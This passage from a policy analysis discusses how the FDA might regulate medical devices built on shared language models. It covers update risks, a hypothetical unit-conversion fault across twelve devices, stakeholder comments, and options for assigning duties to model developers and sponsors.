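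In guidance from 2020, the FDA asks companies to assess such effects and to keep functions separate where they can. That is fairly easy if each function has its own code. With a language model, the appointment scheduler and the dosing adviser may be the same model with different instructions. The ACR warned that it may be hard to tell a model's device functions from its other functions.

Information can also pass from one function to another within a single conversation. If a patient mentions while booking an appointment that they skipped breakfast, the model might use this in its dosing advice. The sponsor could prevent this by starting a new session for each function, but the dosing function might then miss relevant information. Either way, the FDA has good reason to examine how information passes between the functions.

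The policy does little about updates. A developer might update its model to write friendlier appointment reminders and accidentally make its dose calculations worse. If the sponsor considers the update a change only to the scheduler, it may not test the dosing function. When both functions use the same model, the sponsor should assume that any model update changes the device.

### One update, twelve devices

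Suppose twelve companies sell devices that use the same language model to read a patient's weight from clinical notes before calculating a dose. The developer releases a new version that is better overall but now reads pounds as kilograms in one note out of 200, so a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kg) appears to weigh 154 kg. In three of the devices, conventional software compares the weight with earlier measurements and catches the mistake. In the other nine, the patient gets a dose more than twice as large as intended.

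If a company tests the new version on *n* notes, the chance that it sees the fault at least once is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

A sponsor that tests 100 notes has about a 39% chance of finding the fault, and one that tests 600 has about a 95% chance. If each of the nine vulnerable sponsors tested 100 notes, three or four would probably find it, and they might fix their own devices without ever telling the others. Even if each sponsor tested its own set of 600 notes, the chance that all nine would find the fault is only about 63%.

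The developer could test the model on 600 notes once, before release, and have a 95% chance of finding the fault for everyone. It could also correct the model, which the sponsors can't do. But it wouldn't know that three of the devices already catch the error, or whether the other nine have another weakness. The table compares what each company would do under three possible arrangements.

| | Duties on sponsors only | Voluntary master file | Binding duties on the developer |
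|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer tests | Whatever it chooses | Whatever it chooses | A common set of medical tasks before each release |
| What the developer discloses | What its contracts require | Confidential information for the FDA, perhaps with a promise to announce updates | Advance notice, test results and known faults, to every sponsor and the FDA |
| What each sponsor tests | Its whole device, including faults in the model | Its whole device, with better questions from the FDA | Its whole device, concentrating on what the update might affect |
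| What each sponsor discloses | Evidence and reportable incidents, to the FDA | The same, with a reference to the file | The same, plus model faults, to the developer |
| Likely result here | Some sponsors miss the fault | Much the same, unless the FDA connects reports from several devices | The developer probably finds the fault before release |

The master file would help most at the application stage. It would help less on the night of the update, because a description of the old version doesn't reveal a new fault. It could still help the FDA investigate. If two sponsors reported overdoses and both had cited the same file, the agency could quickly find the other ten devices at risk.

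Binding duties on the developer would work better here because the fault is in the model itself. They would add little if one sponsor had caused the problem by telling the model to ignore units, because probably only that sponsor's tests would reveal it. Developers should therefore be responsible for general faults and for giving notice of changes, and sponsors should be responsible for how the finished device performs. If developers had to answer for every device, they would need to understand products they have never seen.

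Binding duties might also lead developers to release improvements more slowly, pass on the expense, or ban medical uses in their terms of service. Light duties, such as a month's notice and continued access to the old version, would be less likely to drive developers away.

### What the commenters want

RAPS, a group for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by late 2026. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

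The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the most detailed responses. The Chamber's members include foundation model providers as well as device makers and health systems. It supports using the grid to decide how much evidence a device needs, but doesn't want the grid to become a new classification system. It wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before placing it on the grid. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risks, as some already have reason to do under the guidance on decision support.

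The Chamber objects to testing general "competency" and would rather have the FDA test the specific tasks a device will perform. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the FDA already plans to choose test elements according to intended use. But if the FDA said that a device had shown "competency" in diabetes care, a doctor might trust it with questions it had never been tested on.

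The FDA and the Chamber disagree more clearly about patients. The FDA may rate software for patients as riskier because they can't check its answers. The Chamber argues that the agency should not assume a higher risk, since software that prepares a patient for a future appointment is less risky than software that recommends an immediate change in medication. The Chamber is right about that difference, and a rule based on how an answer leads to action would be more accurate. But many people who consult an app have no appointment coming up, so the Chamber's exception should depend on whether a professional will review the answer.

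Doctors' organizations are more concerned with who will be responsible. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, and has also proposed a liability framework for clinical AI that calls for clear accountability. Vaidya reported that other provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices. Their argument is strong for faults in a model, which a doctor has no practical way of finding, but weaker when a hospital uses a device for something the sponsor warned against.

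The Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen monitoring afterwards, according to Targeted News Service. Innolitics, by contrast, would accept less review before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in use, the device makers' trade association AdvaMed and other industry groups urged the agency to rely on existing controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation* reports that AdvaMed has also pressed the FDA to make full use of change control plans. Existing controls cover a sponsor's own changes reasonably well, but they deal poorly with changes the sponsor doesn't know about.

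In comments on earlier guidance, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025), which represents technology companies, asked the FDA to clarify what it expects from devices that use another developer's general-purpose model. The association later warned against overly restrictive requirements for generative AI, but accepted that existing approaches would probably need "meaningful adaptation".

In the same consultation on monitoring, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, and medical groups said that manufacturers should do the reporting, according to MedTech Dive. These positions are compatible, but reports from patients and hospitals would be more useful if they identified the version of the model. Otherwise, nobody could tell that faults in different products had the same cause.

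The FDA does not appear to have announced a next step since comments closed on 19 October 2026. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the feedback would inform future guidance.

### How the FDA could reach the model developer

The FDA's advisers have disagreed about how far its role extends. RAPS reported that at a meeting of the agency's digital health committee, some questioned whether the FDA should be involved with generative AI devices at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, and others debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable.

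The objection is most serious for software that does a doctor's work, such as examining symptoms and prescribing treatment on its own. States license doctors, and a company could use the FDA's comparison between testing a device and qualifying a doctor to argue that the agency is trying to license a medical service. The company might also borrow the reasoning of the court that treated laboratory tests as professional services. The AMA firmly distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine.

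But the law that protects medical practice covers health care practitioners who use devices, and software is not a practitioner. The FDA also doesn't need the comparison with doctors. Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device companies already do, and thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes. Lenz is less sure about the monitoring ideas, which may require new legal authority.

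The FDA's authority over model developers is harder to establish. The legal definition of a device includes its components, so the agency could argue that it covers a model built into a device. But a general-purpose model is not made specifically for medical devices, and the FDA's quality rules exempt companies that only make components. A developer that advertised its model to device companies would be easier for the FDA to regulate than one that only sold them access.

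Congress could settle who owes what, and Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants it to act on a related problem. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Such a framework could clarify the duties of a hospital that adapts a foundation model, but the hospital would still depend on the model's developer for information and updates.

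The FDA could act sooner by setting conditions for sponsors. According to Covington, it is already asking what contracts and technical controls could help sponsors detect and respond to model updates. ISO 13485, the quality standard that the FDA's rules now incorporate, also calls for written agreements, where applicable, that suppliers will give notice of changes before making them. Before clearing a higher-risk device, the FDA could require the sponsor to have a fixed version of the model, advance notice of its replacement and enough time to test the new one.

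This would bind developers only through their contracts, so the FDA would not need direct authority over them. It would also give small sponsors more bargaining power. A large developer can easily refuse one startup's request for special terms, but if every sponsor of a high-risk device needed the same terms, a developer that wanted their business would have to offer them. A developer could still refuse, and sponsors would then have to use another company's model or run an open-source one themselves.
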